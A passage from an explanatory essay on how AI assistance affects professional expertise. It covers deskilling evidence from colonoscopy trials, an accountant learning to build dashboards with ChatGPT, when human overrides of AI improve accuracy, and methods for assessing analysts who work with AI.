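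The brothers also warned that people who are already skilled can regress. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Late in 2021, their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

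The fall is large and persisted when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that a comparison of two periods can also reflect seasonal changes or a different mix of patients. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar system. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

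| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and the experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent. The loss in the Polish study could be as small as 1.6 points, so both studies are consistent with a modest loss. The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for its marks, a habit the Norwegians had time to drop.

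Skills can fade over longer periods. Crowston and Bolici cite a company whose accountants relied on automated software for so long that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. This disrupted the business when the company switched to a less automated program.

### Maya's dashboards

Rousse and Scapini accept that beginners can now produce expert-level work without the years of practice. They compare the five stages to a ladder and generative AI to a lift. In their view, expertise is turning into what they call orchestration, the ability to direct a machine's work, judge it and answer for it. They describe three stages through which someone who already knows a field acquires this ability:

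- Awakening is the realisation that a new tool has changed the work so much that familiar intuitions no longer fit.
- Calibration is the practice that follows. The person tries the tool where mistakes are cheap, tests its output against standards she already commands, asks it how to do things instead of only telling it to do them, and compares notes with other users.
- Reimagination begins when she asks whether the task should exist in its present form. The programmer Andrej Karpathy built an app that added pictures of dishes to a menu, then found that Google's Gemini could do this directly, and concluded that the app shouldn't exist.

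Rousse and Scapini relate each stage to the Dreyfus model. Awakening resembles an expert's return to deliberation in an unfamiliar situation, calibration runs from competence to expertise in using the tool, and reimagination corresponds to mastery.

Their main case is an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a chart and dashboard program she had never used. She had 15 years' experience in restaurant accounting and no training in programming. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, and nothing worked. She made progress when she began asking it to teach her the steps and checking every result against her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She noticed that the AI sometimes returned figures for the whole financial year when she had asked for particular days. When ChatGPT kept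 returning to the same answers, she turned to a WhatsApp group, where a financial controller in Mexico City explained how he structured his data.

### Checking work one could not do

Maya can't write the code she uses, but she could check the revenue figure because, after 15 years, she knew what it should be and had a second set of figures to compare it with. Her case shows that someone can test a result without following how the machine reached it, provided they have another way to get the answer. It doesn't show that people can check work they couldn't do, because she could do the part she checked.

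Maya's tests cover only the cases she tries. Suppose her report shows average takings per restaurant for a chain of ten, each of which takes £5,000 on a normal day. The code divides total takings by the number of restaurants with sales that day. On a normal day it gives £5,000, which matches her spreadsheet. On a public holiday, two restaurants close and the other eight take £40,000 between them. The average across the chain is £4,000, but the report still shows £5,000. Maya will find the fault only if she happens to test a day when a restaurant was shut, whereas a programmer might see it by reading the code.

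Rousse and Scapini describe errors that Maya caught. She couldn't have told them about any she missed, and they do not mention anyone else checking her dashboards. Scapini also works for an AI company, and one of the two led the consulting project the case comes from. Their account of how a careful person learns to use a tool is believable, but it is not evidence of how reliably she checks its output.

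Her task was also easier to check than most analysts' work, because past revenue is on record. If an AI system advises the jam company to build a second production line, there is no record to check that advice against. The person checking it has to notice that nobody asked how many hours the existing line stands idle, and someone who has never analysed a factory may well miss that.

People usually get such experience by doing the work. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators said AI was very good at routine jobs such as writing scripts. One estimated that it could finish 60 to 70 per cent of a task, but said the rest still took expertise. The study warns that newcomers who use AI skip much of the hands-on practice that would teach them to check its work.

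Rousse and Scapini share this worry, especially because some research finds that companies exposed to AI are hiring fewer juniors. They propose apprenticeships in which beginners compare AI output with known examples, hear from a mentor why an answer is inadequate, and practise diagnosing failures. Nobody has tested the whole scheme, but the cancer experiments support one part of it, since those trainees learned from AI-marked examples.

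### If machines check better

However well people train, they may not remain better checkers than the AI. In the first cancer experiment, the AI alone classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83.3 per cent), a higher rate than any of the four groups of trainees achieved. He and colleagues recorded how often trainees went against the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which shows where the trainees fell short of its accuracy.

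| Who made the final decision | AI errors corrected, out of 5 | Correct AI answers overturned, out of 25 | Scans right, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Trainees with AI only while judging | 3.3 | 5.7 | 22.6 |
| Trainees who also had AI in the workshop | 3.3 | 3.9 | 24.4 |

Both groups of trainees caught about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, but they introduced more errors than they corrected. Learning with the AI made trainees less likely to overturn a correct answer but no better at spotting a wrong one.

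In general, if a tool is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, and a person corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and overturns a fraction *d* of its correct answers, the person improves the result only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

For the better group of trainees, *c* was 0.655 and *d* was 0.155, so they would have improved on the AI's accuracy only if it had been wrong more than about 19 per cent of the time. It was wrong 17 per cent of the time. With a tool that erred on 5 per cent of scans, the same values of *c* and *d* would lower accuracy by about 11 percentage points. As tools improve, checkers have to become much more reluctant to overrule them to avoid lowering accuracy. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review that draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, concludes that combining people with AI does not guarantee a better result than either achieves alone.

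The trainees were novices, and experienced radiologists might have done better. Even novices, though, could outperform the AI by voting. He and colleagues calculated how trainees would have done if they had voted in groups of three. Among those who had the AI both times, the majority would have been right on 88.8 per cent of scans, five percentage points better than the AI alone, because the trainees did not all make the same mistakes. A client with an important decision may therefore gain more from several assisted analysts who work separately than from one.

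Rousse and Scapini want people to keep both judgement and answerability. Their case for answerability is stronger, because it would hold even if machines judged better. They regard delivering a piece of work as a promise to stand behind it, to listen when the client complains, and to make amends if it fails. They quote the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of a full bureaucracy, in which "there is nobody left with whom one can argue". They accept that future systems might be able to behave responsibly towards people, but think we should still not hand the role over completely.

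However, someone can answer for work without checking every piece of it. A jam company answers for every jar it sells, though nobody tastes each one. If a program proves better than an analyst at finding errors, she can let it do the checking and still be the person the client calls. She should not overrule it just to show that she is in charge. But her promise is worth less if she can't tell when the program has failed, because then she can only apologise and pay. Rousse and Scapini leave open whether the orchestrator role will last or give way to fuller automation.

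### What an assessor can test

An assessor can start by giving the analyst a problem to solve without AI, even if she will always have the tool at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of people who practise with AI, argues that unaided skill matters most where the tool is weakest, because somebody has to catch its errors there. An employer who wants to know her Dreyfus stage also needs an unaided test, because when she uses the tool he can't tell whether he is rating her perception or the tool's output. He should repeat the test from time to time, in case her skill fades as the accountants' did.

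*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a registered trial plan, is a good template for testing analysts who work with AI. Junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later. Two raters score each piece independently, without knowing who produced it or how. Testing criticism separately from drafting is wise because an analyst may be much better at one than the other.

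The assessor can test how well candidates find errors by planting faults in AI-written analyses. One might give the break-even odds as a probability, and another might count profit twice or omit an obvious option. Some of the analyses must be sound, or a candidate who objects to everything will get full marks. In this invented example, two candidates each read ten faulty analyses and ten sound ones. The last two columns show what the same habits would lead to at work if one analysis in ten were faulty.

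| | Faulty ones flagged, out of 10 | Sound ones flagged, out of 10 | Faults caught per 100 analyses | False alarms per 100 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 6 | 9 of 10 | 54 |
| Ben | 7 | 1 | 7 of 10 | 9 |

Anna would find two more faults than Ben and raise 45 more false alarms. If re-examining a sound analysis costs £500, the extra alarms cost £22,500, so Anna is the better choice only if a missed fault costs more than £11,250. She is probably the better choice for a firm deciding on £12 million production lines, while Ben would be better for one that produces weekly sales summaries. Ten analyses of each kind are too few to separate analysts who perform similarly, so the assessor should use more if possible.

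The test is limited because assessors can plant only faults they have thought of. Rousse and Scapini recommend that organisations keep shared libraries of AI failures for teaching beginners, and these libraries would also supply more realistic faults. Candidates will look harder than usual if they know errors are there, so it is better to plant a few in ordinary work, after telling staff that this will happen from time to time.

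Finally, the assessor should test the analyst and the tool together, on questions whose answers he already knows, and compare the result with what each achieves alone. In the cancer experiment, trainees who learned with the AI scored 71.0 per cent unaided and 81.3 per cent with its help. The AI alone scored 83.3 per cent, which a hospital comparing only the trainees' two scores would miss. The analyst should use the tool as she normally would, with any colleagues or spreadsheets she relies on to check it. The assessor will need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the tool, because a person who improved on the old version's results may make the new version's worse.
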